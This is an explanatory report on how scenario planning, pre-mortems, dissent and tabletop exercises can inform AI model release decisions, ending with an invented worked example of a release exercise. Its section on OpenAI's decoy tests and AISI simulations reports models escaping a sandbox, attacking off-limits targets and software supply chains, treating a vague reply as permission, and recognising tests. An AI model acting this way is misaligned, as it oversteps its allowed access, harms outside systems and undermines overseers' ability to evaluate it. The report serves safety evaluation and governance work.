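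The most relevant result for release decisions came from a third workshop, at a federal agency, where 27 experts chose among four ways to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. The options ranged from committing to specific projects, the least flexible, to setting money aside and choosing projects later, the most flexible. After seeing all the scenarios, the experts still chose the least flexible option in half their answers, down from 65%, while support for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. For an AI model, the flexible option might be a launch in stages or a launch date that depends on a test result.

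The workshops had no control group because the agencies needed everyone's advice. The experts would not be accountable for their recommendations, and they used the scenarios only once. Phadnis and colleagues did not measure how long the effect lasted.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) reports a controlled experiment in which participants used a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. The tool presented the future as scenarios to one group and as a forecast to the other. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group more often chose robust strategies, which perform acceptably across the whole range of possible futures.

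### Leaving a plan that has stopped working

None of those studies required people to give up a plan of their own. *Overcoming strategic persistence* came closer, using a business simulation in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Players who analysed several scenarios were more likely to switch because the analysis built their belief in the new strategy. The size of this effect depended on how well the player had performed earlier.

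If that mechanism also operates in companies, a scenario that covers only the launch plan's flaws is incomplete. The decision-maker also needs an alternative they can believe in, such as a vetted launch that keeps the announced date. But the simulation was a game, and its players could abandon a strategy without disappointing investors or explaining themselves to staff.

### The pre-mortem and its 30 per cent

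A pre-mortem is quicker than scenario planning. Participants imagine that the plan has failed and spend a few minutes writing down why, then the group collects the reasons and looks for changes to the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method, wrote in Harvard Business Review in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, a figure consultants have repeated since.

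*Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), a study cited in support of the pre-mortem, asked people to explain imaginary events. Some participants learned that the event had definitely happened or definitely would happen, while for others the outcome was uncertain. People gave fuller explanations when the event was certain, and more of their reasons were specific occurrences. Whether the event lay in the past or the future made little difference. Since the events were imaginary, nobody could check whether the reasons were correct. The finding supports the pre-mortem's instruction to treat failure as a fact, but it does not show how accurately participants spot real dangers.

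*Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) is a better test of the method itself. Its 178 participants read a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university. One group did a pre-mortem, while other groups wrote a general critique, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or did no critique. Participants rated their confidence in the plan before and after. The pre-mortem lowered confidence more than any other method, including the list of cons, for which participants also looked only for problems.

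Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were already too confident. The experiment didn't establish that, and a pre-mortem on an excellent plan might make people wrongly nervous. Klein was also testing a technique he had invented. The participants had not written the flu plan and would lose nothing if someone changed it. In the escalation experiments, by contrast, students who were responsible for a choice gave less credit to reports that criticised it. A product chief might write an honest list of reasons for failure and still consider each one unlikely.

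Even so, a pre-mortem takes only an hour. It could plausibly also give quiet staff a reason to name a problem, because everyone in the room has to supply one, but the 2010 experiment did not test this.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A group can also ask someone to argue against the plan. In **devil's advocacy**, a person criticises the plan's assumptions without having to offer an alternative. In **dialectical inquiry**, a second person or team builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis compared both methods with the "expert approach", in which decision-makers only receive a recommendation. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the expert approach, but dialectical inquiry had no reliable advantage over it.

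Much of this research took place in laboratories, where participants often worked from a written case or a prediction task with a known answer. Researchers could therefore score decisions as better or worse, which nobody can do for a model release until much later, if ever. But the participants had seldom spent a year working on the plan they were judging, as people deciding on a model release may have.

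In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared groups containing a person who really held a minority view with groups in which someone argued that view as a devil's advocate. They tested three versions of the role, which differed in what the others knew about the advocate's own opinion. The authentic dissenter prompted more original thoughts than any version of the devil's advocate. In a companion experiment the same year, people who had faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for the view they already held.

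Schwenk's and Nemeth's findings are compatible because he compared an appointed critic with no critic, while she compared an appointed critic with a sincere one. If some of an AI company's staff oppose a launch, the company should therefore let one of them argue against it rather than assign that role to a colleague who supports it. The assigned colleague can say afterwards that he was only doing his job, and others can discount his argument for the same reason.

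But sincere dissenters face the same risks that keep other staff quiet, and a company may have none left in its release discussions by launch week. Nemeth also counted people's thoughts rather than their decisions, and a group might produce many original ideas about a model's dangers but still vote to release it.

### Games about advanced AI

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game about a race to build AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In the standard version, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible advances, without knowing what the others will do. A facilitator then announces the results. If a team builds the most advanced AI, a dice roll usually determines whether that AI is safe, and the odds are better if the players have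 invested in safety.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members already tend to worry about AI. The rest were for existing groups, including university courses, think tanks and, in four games, AI companies. In 39 games, at least some players had expert knowledge of the field or were training for it.

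Companies raced in almost every game in which they made their research public. Those close to the final technology either ignored safety until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. Agreements to slow down were rare, and players often broke them. Some governments took strong action on safety early, then turned to other goals.

It is hard to say how much of this the games revealed, because the three facilitators who supplied the observations also designed the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper with one colleague. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also say they built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so the racing partly reflects the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss most of these limits. They don't report players' opinions before and after a game, or whether the four AI-company groups changed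 anything at work.

RAND, an American policy research institute, runs a series of games called Infinite Potential. Its summary covers 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. In each, AI had advanced faster than governance, and players had to propose immediate and longer-term responses. The five scenarios included a cyber surprise, European energy and energy politics on the Korean peninsula, so the games covered much more than loss of control over AI. The 26 games were part of a larger programme, for which Girven, who works on it, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, each taking about two hours.

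RAND designed the series mainly to find out what governments and other institutions should prepare. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes the "Robot Insurgency" game, in which players act as the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president on national security. The findings come from players' feedback about what they would have needed in the crisis. This feedback can be useful, but it doesn't show that the game changed any player's view, and no player was deciding whether a developer should release a model.

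Three exercises that RAND Europe ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials, may come closest to a lab's own problem. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how the officials played cabinet members whose government had backed FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting their own mistake. They had no trigger agreed beforehand, so they spent time debating whether they faced a crisis instead of responding to it. An AI company's executives could easily do the same, though a discussion among officials can't prove that they would.

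Tabletop exercises in general have little better evidence behind them. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 papers on exercises in computing and cybersecurity. Six discussed whether the exercise had worked, but none of the six reported using a specific research method to find out. It is therefore unclear whether such exercises change judgement. An exercise can still reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to switch off a customer's access, and the company can confirm this afterwards by checking its procedures.

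### From a changed judgement to a changed decision

Almost all of this research measured what people thought, wrote or recommended. A leader can change her mind about a danger and still make the same decision, sometimes for good reasons.

Suppose a serious misuse incident would cost a company $500 million. Delaying the launch to finish more safeguards would cost $40 million and halve the chance of the incident. The delay pays for itself only if that chance is above 16%, because half of 16% of $500 million is $40 million. Launching only to vetted customers would also halve the chance but would cost $20 million, so it pays for itself above 8%. If a pre-mortem raises the chief executive's estimate from 5% to 10%, she would still reject the delay, but she would now accept the vetted launch if someone had offered it. These figures are invented and count only the company's own losses, but they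 show how an exercise can change a decision-maker's estimate without changing the launch date.

Other obstacles are unrelated to the size of the risk. The person whose view changed may not be the person who decides, or the new view may fade before the sign-off meeting. None of these experiments tested whether it fades. Shell's experience suggests that the organisation matters too. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026) reports that Shell's later scenarios, though perhaps less brilliant, had a far deeper impact because senior leaders owned them. Shell also had to train people, coordinate their work and redesign its overall planning system.

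The choice of method therefore depends on what keeps the evidence from influencing the decision. If the team is too sure of its plan, a pre-mortem takes the least effort of the remedies with experimental support. If leaders see only two options, launching or not launching, scoring several scenarios against a list of release options is more promising. Leaders who never hear objections need someone who really disagrees. If nobody knows who would act in an emergency, a tabletop exercise is the natural choice, although it has the weakest record of persuading decision-makers.

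### The methods compared

| Method | What it changes | Strength of evidence | Best use before a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario planning with several scenarios | Views of particular options; preference for flexible or robust plans. Effects on overall confidence conflict | Moderate: experiments, plus workshops with real experts but no control group | Comparing full, staged and vetted launches while the plan can still change |
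| Pre-mortem | Lowers confidence in a plan | Limited: one direct comparison, with people who did not own the plan. No evidence for 30% better accuracy | A quick check on a team that seems too sure |
| Devil's advocacy | Improves decisions compared with an unchallenged recommendation | Moderate in the laboratory, untested on committed AI leaders | When no sincere critic is available |
| Authentic dissent | More original thoughts than a role-played critic prompts | Limited: small-group experiments that did not measure real decisions | Letting staff who oppose the launch make their own case |
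| Tabletop games about AI | Players report lessons and missing preparations; nobody has published a measured change in judgement | Weak: facilitators' reflections and players' feedback | Finding gaps in authority, information and emergency plans |

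## Writing scenarios that bear on the release

Scenarios changed what the transport experts thought of particular investments because each expert had a list of investments to judge. AI scenarios often lack such a list of options. A story in which AI systems gradually take over the economy may be plausible and alarming but give a chief executive no reason to launch in September rather than July. To affect a release, a scenario has to end differently depending on which option the company picks, and staff have to be able to test some part of it before the launch.

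### From the decision to a test

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation for AI developers. They want companies to write scenarios as chains of measurable steps, so that staff can estimate and test each step separately. Their framework, which they wrote at the research group SaferAI, starts from the risk. Someone preparing a release exercise should start from the decision:

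1. State the decision and its alternatives. A company whose new model is very good at finding software flaws might choose between a general launch on 15 June, a launch to vetted customers on the same day, and a six-week delay in which it hires weekend staff to watch for misuse.
2. Name the harm, including who suffers it and how badly. "Cyber misuse" is too vague to work with. "Forty hospitals lose their booking system for a week" is specific enough.
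3. Write the causal chain from the release to the harm, one event per step. Nuclear engineers work forwards from a first event to its consequences (an event tree) and backwards from a failure to its possible causes (a fault tree). It helps to do both, because people who only reason forwards tend to stop at one story.
4. Mark the steps the company controls. A company that runs the model on its own servers controls who gets an account, what the model refuses and how fast staff cut off an abuser. For a model with published weights, the main step to mark is the release itself.
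5. Attach an observable sign to each step. This is something a person could see or count if the step were happening, or if the model were able to bring it about.
6. Turn the sign into a test. Write down who runs it, on which version of the model, and which result counts as a failure.

For the hospital case, the result might look like this:

| Step in the chain | Does the company control it? | Observable sign | Test before launch |
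| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A thief logs in with a stolen corporate account | Partly | A login that doesn't fit the customer's habits | Staff play the thief with test accounts and count how many logins succeed |
| The model helps with the attack | Yes | The model answers requests it should refuse | A red team disguises such requests and counts the answers |
| The thief breaks into the booking supplier | No | The model can complete an attack of this difficulty | The model attempts one in a sealed simulation |
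| Staff fail to cut off the account in time | Yes | Hours between the first alert and the cut-off | An unannounced drill on a Sunday |
| Hospitals can't restore their bookings | No | Hospitals have no working backup | None; ask the hospitals' technical staff |

Vetting customers makes the first step harder, weekend staff make the fourth less likely, and an unchanged general launch does neither. But if the thief could do just as much with a model already on sale, all three options would lead to the same harm, and the scenario would give no reason to choose between them.

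Someone still has to decide how difficult the simulated attack in the third row should be. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of success by a given amount. Their example is a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of getting malware into one of America's 500 largest listed companies. A score on tasks chosen this way can be tied to a change in real-world risk, unlike most benchmark scores.

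They also pair each measure of danger with a measure of protection. In their fictional example, if a model solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises, its developer must maintain a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. The risk a company will tolerate and the model's measured capability therefore determine how strong the safeguards must be.

Campos and colleagues recommend that companies do most of this work before the final training run. Strong security takes a long time to build, and people who write scenarios months before a launch face less pressure to meet the launch date. This would leave only the measurements and an open-ended search for surprises for the busy weeks before launch.

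Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks and found concrete scenarios or causal pathways in only two, those of Meta and xAI. xAI breaks the making of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. One of Meta's scenarios is a fully automated attack on a well-defended corporate network, carried out in a short time or for significantly less than the black-market price. The harm is clear, but without numbers for "significantly less" and "short", no model could fail a test based on this scenario. None of the twelve companies gave probabilities for its scenarios or a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model.

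Those scores may be too harsh. Stelling and colleagues also work at SaferAI, used its framework as their standard, and didn't count system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on threat modelling, so companies may write better scenarios than the ones in their frameworks.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have to write scenarios for their most capable models, even if they don't plan an exercise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the text on an unofficial website.

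The Code concerns "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. A signatory lists the systemic risks its model could pose and develops scenarios for each. The list must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the scenarios are meant to anticipate how a risk could appear in real-world settings.

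The rule on scenarios is a single sentence, and it requires only that their number and detail be "appropriate". The duties that follow give the scenarios more weight. A signatory has to:

- build a model of each risk on the scenarios and estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate";
- define measurable tiers of risk for the four compulsory risks, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached;
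- add a safety margin, in case the model improves later, the tests missed some of its ability, or someone gets round the safeguards;
- go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable;
- report the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold.

The last duty is the most similar to the observable signs in the hospital table. A company that writes "this holds unless criminals find a way past our filter" has named an event to watch for and must update its report if that event happens.

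The scenario rule doesn't require a company to compare release options or mark the steps it controls. A signatory could therefore satisfy it with a scenario that doesn't help the decision owner choose between a general launch and a vetted one. A company that follows the six steps for each of its listed risks will probably also meet the scenario rule with little extra work.

### OpenAI's decoy tests

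After its models broke into Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI could describe from experience a causal chain in which a model receives a task it can't solve, looks for a shortcut, and attacks the systems around the task. OpenAI could safely reproduce the middle step, the search for a shortcut, because it controlled both the task and the environment.

It took the hardest tasks from the same set of exercises and put them in a simulated environment with decoys, which were off-limits targets that a model might attack instead of doing its work. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it hadn't just given up. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's launch announcement two days later put Sol's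 figure at 48%, which is still far above Astra's.

Astra's pass is informative because Sol failed. If no model had ever failed, the test might not be able to catch anything. But the result covers a narrow set of conditions. OpenAI ran these tests without its production safeguards, so Sol's 56% attack rate doesn't apply to ordinary customer use.

Even if a model fails none of 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could be about 3%. At that rate, a model given 1,000 such tasks a day would fail about 30 of them.

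Passing the test also does not show why the model behaved well. If its training included similar traps, it might have learned to avoid those and little else. It might also have recognised that it was being tested. On 9 September OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how the decoy test related to training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

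Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, show how much the results depend on the setting. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the opposite ranking, with Astra attacking out-of-bounds targets more often than Sol. Astra completed an attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

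AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, so its test also measured what the model attempts rather than what the finished product allows. AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed it was in a simulation. Some of the difference between the models' results may also come from skill, since a weaker model that tries the same attack will finish it less often.

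The decoy tests alone might have led a company to conclude that Astra stays within bounds, and AISI's simulations alone that it doesn't. A release decision therefore needs several scenarios for the same harm, preferably with some from outside the company. Incidents are a good source of scenarios, but AISI warns that evaluators also need to find failures that no earlier model has shown. Campos and colleagues propose looking for these by red-teaming without a fixed list of dangers, then revising the scenarios. Stelling and colleagues found no framework that committed its company to making those revisions.

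Tests of this kind may also become less informative with each new model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested. If so, the same score is weaker evidence of alignment for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra.

### When a delay pays for itself

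A company can do the break-even sum from the $500 million misuse example for any scenario that names a harm and a set of options. Suppose a six-week delay costs C = $300 million, the harm would cost L = $50 billion, and the safeguards added during the delay would remove r = 60% of the risk. All three figures are invented. If p is the chance that launching on time leads to the harm, the delay pays when

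p × r × L > C

The break-even value of p is C ÷ (r × L), or $300 million ÷ $30 billion, which is 1%. At p = 2% the delay prevents $600 million of harm on average, twice what it costs.

Now suppose the company has a test that catches 80% of real dangers and raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless models. At p = 2%, 20 of every 1,000 launches like this one would end in the harm. The test raises an alarm for 16 of those 20 and for 98 of the other 980. Of the 114 alarms, 16 are real, so the chance of harm after an alarm is about 14%. Of the 886 passes, 4 are wrong, so the chance after a pass is about 0.45%.

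Most of the harm may fall on hospitals, patients and others outside the company. If the company bears a tenth of it, its own loss is $5 billion and its private break-even rises to 10%.

| | Chance of harm | Average harm a delay prevents, for everyone | Average loss a delay prevents, for the company | Cost of the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any test | 2% | $600 million | $60 million | $300 million |
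| After an alarm | 14% | $4.2 billion | $420 million | $300 million |
| After a pass | 0.45% | $135 million | $14 million | $300 million |

Without a test, the company launches although society would be better off if it waited. With a good test, both would launch after a pass and wait after an alarm, so the test can align the company's interest with everyone else's without relying on the company's conscience. But if the test raised false alarms for 20% of harmless models, the chance of harm after an alarm would be only 7.5%, and the company would launch even though society would still want to wait. Developers therefore have a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to reduce false alarms.

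The same arithmetic shows when a test is useless. A decision-maker who counted all the harm would launch only if the chance of danger were below 1%. It starts at 2%, so a test can change her decision only if a pass lowers the chance enough. With 10% false alarms, the test has to catch more than about 55% of real dangers to do that. If it caught only 20%, the chance after a pass would be 1.8%, and she should delay whatever the result. With the 80% test, she could launch after a pass, which would be the result most of the time. Compared with always delaying, this would save about $146 million on average, counting both the cost of delays and the harm, provided the results arrived before the launch date.

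The sum leaves out some of a delay's effects on people outside the company. Rivals pick up part of the company's lost sales, so society loses less from those missed sales than the company does. Users also go without the model for six weeks, which adds to society's loss.

### Errors in scenario writing

Sceptics can fairly object that nobody knows p, and that an invented 2% looks like a real estimate once it appears on a slide. Campos and colleagues concede in a footnote that quantifying the link between capabilities and risks remains challenging. Long chains make the problem worse because the errors multiply. Five steps at 50% each give an overall chance of 3%, while five at 70% give 17%, and few people can reliably tell a 50% step from a 70% one.

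A company can avoid this problem by calculating the break-even first and then asking only whether p is above or below it. Several people should estimate p separately, and the company should keep the whole range instead of the average. In the example, a range of 3% to 10% favours the delay, and a range of 0.1% to 0.5% favours the launch. If the estimates run from 0.3% to 5%, they can't settle the decision, and the company needs a better test more than another discussion. The company should also estimate the cost of delay as a range, because that cost changes the break-even. A developer that would lose $2 billion from the delay has a break-even of nearly 7%. Koessler and Schuett prefer techniques without numbers for catastrophic risks, but still advise companies to attempt quantification because it makes concerns concrete and easier to compare.

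A single figure for the harm can mislead even if it is the correct average. Suppose the harm, if it occurs, has a 90% chance of costing $5 billion, a 9% chance of costing $50 billion and a 1% chance of costing $4.1 trillion. The average is still $50 billion, but $41 billion of it comes from the rarest outcome. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. If someone drops the worst case as too speculative, the average falls to about $9 billion, the break-even rises to about 5.5%, and the delay is no longer worthwhile at p = 2%. A company that counts only its own losses makes the same omission, because it can't lose more than it owns.

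For such outcomes, the company should write a separate scenario and limit its probability, regardless of the average. Campos and colleagues give the example of no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. American aviation regulators set a far stricter limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, rather than leaving manufacturers to choose their own. An AI company that sets its own limit can set it too loosely, but outsiders can at least see the number and dispute it.

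Vivid stories also invite the conjunction fallacy. If each of five steps has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five happening is only 33%. To correct for the fallacy, the facilitator can ask participants to estimate the chance of the general harm before they read the story. Participants then estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these estimates. If the result is higher than their estimate for the general harm, they have committed the fallacy and should estimate again.

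A dishonest customer could attack a hospital using a genuine account, so a company that blocks the stolen account may wrongly think it has prevented such attacks. Koessler and Schuett recommend the fishbone method for finding other ways the same harm could happen. Participants draw the harm as the head of a fish and the main types of cause, such as people, equipment and procedures, as its bones. They then keep asking how each type could lead to the harm.

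Scenarios chosen because the model will pass them are harder to detect. A team that wants to launch can pick an attack the model is bad at, or set the threshold too high for the model to reach. Stelling and colleagues admit that their scoring wouldn't reveal that a company had set a threshold too high. They also describe xAI removing thresholds from its framework. The draft contained specific ones, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for hacking. The final version, published in August, left them out. The order of events doesn't prove why xAI removed them, but outsiders could no longer use them to judge the next model.

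The best protection is to set the scenario, the test and the result that counts as failure before anyone has seen how the model performs, and to record the reason for every later change. Someone with no responsibility for the launch should choose the scenarios. The company should also run the test on a model known to misbehave, as Sol was after July. If that model passes, the test is too easy. Opponents of a launch can cheat too, by writing a test that no model could pass, so the company should also run it on a model that everyone accepts as safe.

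## Running the exercise before the date is fixed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, made the Safety Advisory Group responsible for calling safety drills at least once a year. Staff would use the drills to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and to work out how to stress-test their response "against the pressures of our business or our culture". thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes a shorter OpenAI summary that gives this stress test as the drills' only purpose.

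The promise lasted sixteen months. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI gave drills a lower priority and dropped the yearly minimum. It did not disclose how many drills it had held or what it had learned from them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a new version is coming, so the drills may return.

OpenAI still holds exercises of some kind. In October 2026 a spokesperson said its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. The spokesperson did not say whether the chief executive takes part or whether an exercise has ever changed a release.

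OpenAI was responding to an Axios report about a different sort of planning. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the public and political revolt that would follow an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Their planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress to shape the laws that would follow. Anthropic declined to comment.

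### Rehearsing a response or testing a plan

The planning that Axios describes starts after the disaster. In a rehearsal like this, players take the launch as given and practise what to do next, such as whom to phone, what to tell the public and how to shut off access. They may discover that the company has no staff on weekends, and it can then hire someone, but nobody asks them whether the launch should wait until it has. Only a test of the release plan can move the launch, because it starts while the date, the customers and the safeguards are still open and ends with a choice between them.

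Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. If they are right, the event could involve a model that a company is about to release, which is a strong reason to test release plans as well as speeches to Congress. Safety teams may already test release plans in private.

The 2023 framework contained two example scenarios about release and development decisions. In one, a newly trained model reached the "High" level for persuasion. In the other, staff found a better way of prompting a model and forecast that its successor would reach "Critical" in cybersecurity within six months. In both, the advisers accepted the evidence, the chief executive agreed with them, the board did not overrule anyone and the safeguards worked. Neither scenario included a customer waiting for the model or a rival launching first.

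OpenAI wrote these examples to explain its procedure, so they didn't need to include conflict. As drills, they would have left out the business pressure that the company had promised to test itself against. The six months' notice was also generous. When OpenAI's staff concluded in August 2026 that they could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, its release was four weeks away.

### Design choices and the resistance they address

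Timing matters most, and the best time to run the exercise is after the first capability results but before anyone outside the company has heard a launch date. Before those results, players mostly have to guess. Once outsiders have heard a date, the company's leaders are probably as hard to persuade as the transport experts who began fully certain. If the date is already public, the facilitator can treat it as fixed and use the exercise to test options for who gets access and with what safeguards.

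The decision owner should take part in the exercise in person, because a deputy can only guess what she would accept. She could also easily discount a written summary of the session, as people tend to do with criticism of their own plans. Staff will watch her reactions and limit what they say, so she should write her answers when everyone else does and speak last. A second decision-maker also helps, such as a board member with no part in the plan, who receives the same information in another room and decides the same question. If the two disagree, the decision owner explains why in writing.

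The facilitator has more power than the players tend to notice, because the facilitator decides whether a filter would have caught an attack or how long an alert would have gone unread. Someone whose bonus depends on the launch may unintentionally go easy on the plan. An outsider doesn't have that problem but may get technical details wrong, which gives the players an excuse to dismiss the whole scenario. A good arrangement is an outside facilitator assisted by an engineer who knows the systems but works on a different product.

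Before each discussion, players privately write down their estimate of the risk and the release option they prefer. The facilitator reads out the range of answers without names. An engineer who fears looking like a troublemaker can thus find out whether others share her doubts before she has to voice them. Writing answers privately also prevents the first estimate spoken aloud from influencing the others.

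Nemeth's experiments suggest that people who really oppose a plan are more useful than people assigned to oppose it. The facilitator can find real opponents by asking staff in confidence how they would vote if the decision were theirs, then invite two who would vote no, so that neither is the only dissenter. The two should write their own case, without edits from the launch team. If nobody on the staff objects, the facilitator can ask whether an outside evaluator who has tested the model has doubts.

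A committed leader can dismiss an imagined scenario as something that would never happen, but a real incident is harder to dismiss. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and four other unnamed services, Fortune reports. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its improved monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox (an isolated test environment) and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is probably a best case, because OpenAI was testing its own system on an incident it had already studied. A facilitator can still give players this timeline and ask what their company would do with those 30 hours on a holiday weekend.

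Smaller incidents make good injects too. A hacker allegedly stole data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers with the help of Chinese AI models. Curi, citing the security firm CrowdStrike, reports that he also asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where he could sell the data. The case is usefully difficult because Anthropic's product played only a minor part, and narrower access to it might not have prevented the theft. Real incidents can't cover dangers that haven't occurred yet, so at least one inject should be invented.

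In one inject, a rival should launch first. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable protection. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Nobody could do all of that on the day of the launch, so the inject shows whether the players wait for the facts or start cutting tests immediately.

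Finally, before the decision owner sees any injects, she writes down what result would move the date, including how much proof of danger she would need. If she answers "nothing", the facilitator can stop arguing about the date and spend the time on access and safeguards.

### A worked example

The company in the hospital scenario, here called Calder, was choosing between a general launch on 15 June, a launch to vetted customers on the same day, and a six-week delay. In this example, 15 June is the first day of Calder's annual developer conference. The conference date is public, but Calder has not yet told anyone outside the company that it will launch the model there. Calder runs the exercise on Tuesday 4 May, six weeks before the conference, and sends out invitations announcing the launch on Friday 7 May. All the details and figures are invented.

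Nine people take part:

- The chief executive plays herself and makes the decision.
- The head of product, who wrote the launch plan, defends it.
- The finance chief has worked out what each option would cost.
- The head of security answers for monitoring and staffing.
- An analyst who reviews misuse alerts and a researcher who has privately argued for a delay present the case against the plan.
- A board member makes the same decision in another room.
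- An outside facilitator runs the session, and an engineer from another product plays the customers, the press and the rival.

| Time | What happens | What people write down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friday 30 April | Players read a four-page briefing with the test results so far | Chance that a general launch leads to a serious attack; preferred option |
| Tuesday, 9:00 | The facilitator presents the three options and the range of answers | The chief executive's answer to "What result would move the date?", which only the facilitator reads |
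| 9:20 | The analyst and the researcher speak for ten minutes each, then the head of product replies | The best argument against one's own preferred option |
| 10:00 | Inject 1: a bad red-team result | New estimate and preferred option |
| 10:40 | Inject 2: a rival launches | What Calder should do in the next 24 hours |
| 11:20 | Break | |
| 11:30 | Inject 3: an alert on a holiday weekend | Who acts, when, and with whose permission |
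| 12:10 | The board member joins and reads out her decision | Final estimate and preferred option, before she speaks |
| 12:30 | Discussion; the chief executive speaks last and decides | The decision, the reasons, and a name and deadline for each change |
| 13:00 | End | |

In the first inject, set on 20 May, the red team has produced a working attack on the model in 3 of 40 attempts. The chief executive had written that she would move the release date if more than one attempt in twenty succeeded. The facilitator chose a result slightly above that limit to see whether she would keep to it.

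The head of product objects that 40 attempts are too few. He has a point, because a model exactly at the limit, with a true success rate of one in twenty, would give three or more successes about 32% of the time. With 400 attempts, the same observed rate of 7.5% would mean 30 successes, and a model at the limit would produce that many or more only about 2% of the time. The players agree on 400 attempts, then argue about what to do until the results arrive. The chief executive rules that access will stay restricted, which puts the burden of proof on those who want a general launch.

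**Inject 2.** On 25 May a rival publicly releases a model with similar hacking skills. The head of product wants to bring the launch forward by a week. The facilitator asks who has checked the rival's safeguards. Nobody has, and the engineers think checking them would take several days. The finance chief raises his estimate of lost sales from a vetted launch from $90 million to $120 million, because some customers won't wait. The chief executive keeps the original launch date.

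In Inject 3, the facilitator jumps ahead to 2 a.m. on Sunday 4 July, nineteen days after a general launch. A corporate account is using the model to break into the firm that runs the hospitals' booking software. The monitoring system raises an alert, but the automatic cut-off fails, much as an OpenAI training run kept going in September when staff expected it to stop. The facilitator asks the head of security to open the real staff rota. Monday is a public holiday, so nobody is on shift until Tuesday. She thinks somebody would probably check their messages at 9 a.m. on Monday, 31 hours after the alert. The analyst adds that only the sales director can suspend such a large customer.

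By the end, the chief executive has raised her estimate of the risk from 2% to 5%. The finance chief puts Calder's own loss from such an attack at $5 billion and assumes that either alternative would remove 60% of the risk. A vetted launch is then worth its $120 million cost if the risk is above 4%, and a full delay is worth its $300 million cost above 10%. She chooses the vetted launch and records these changes:

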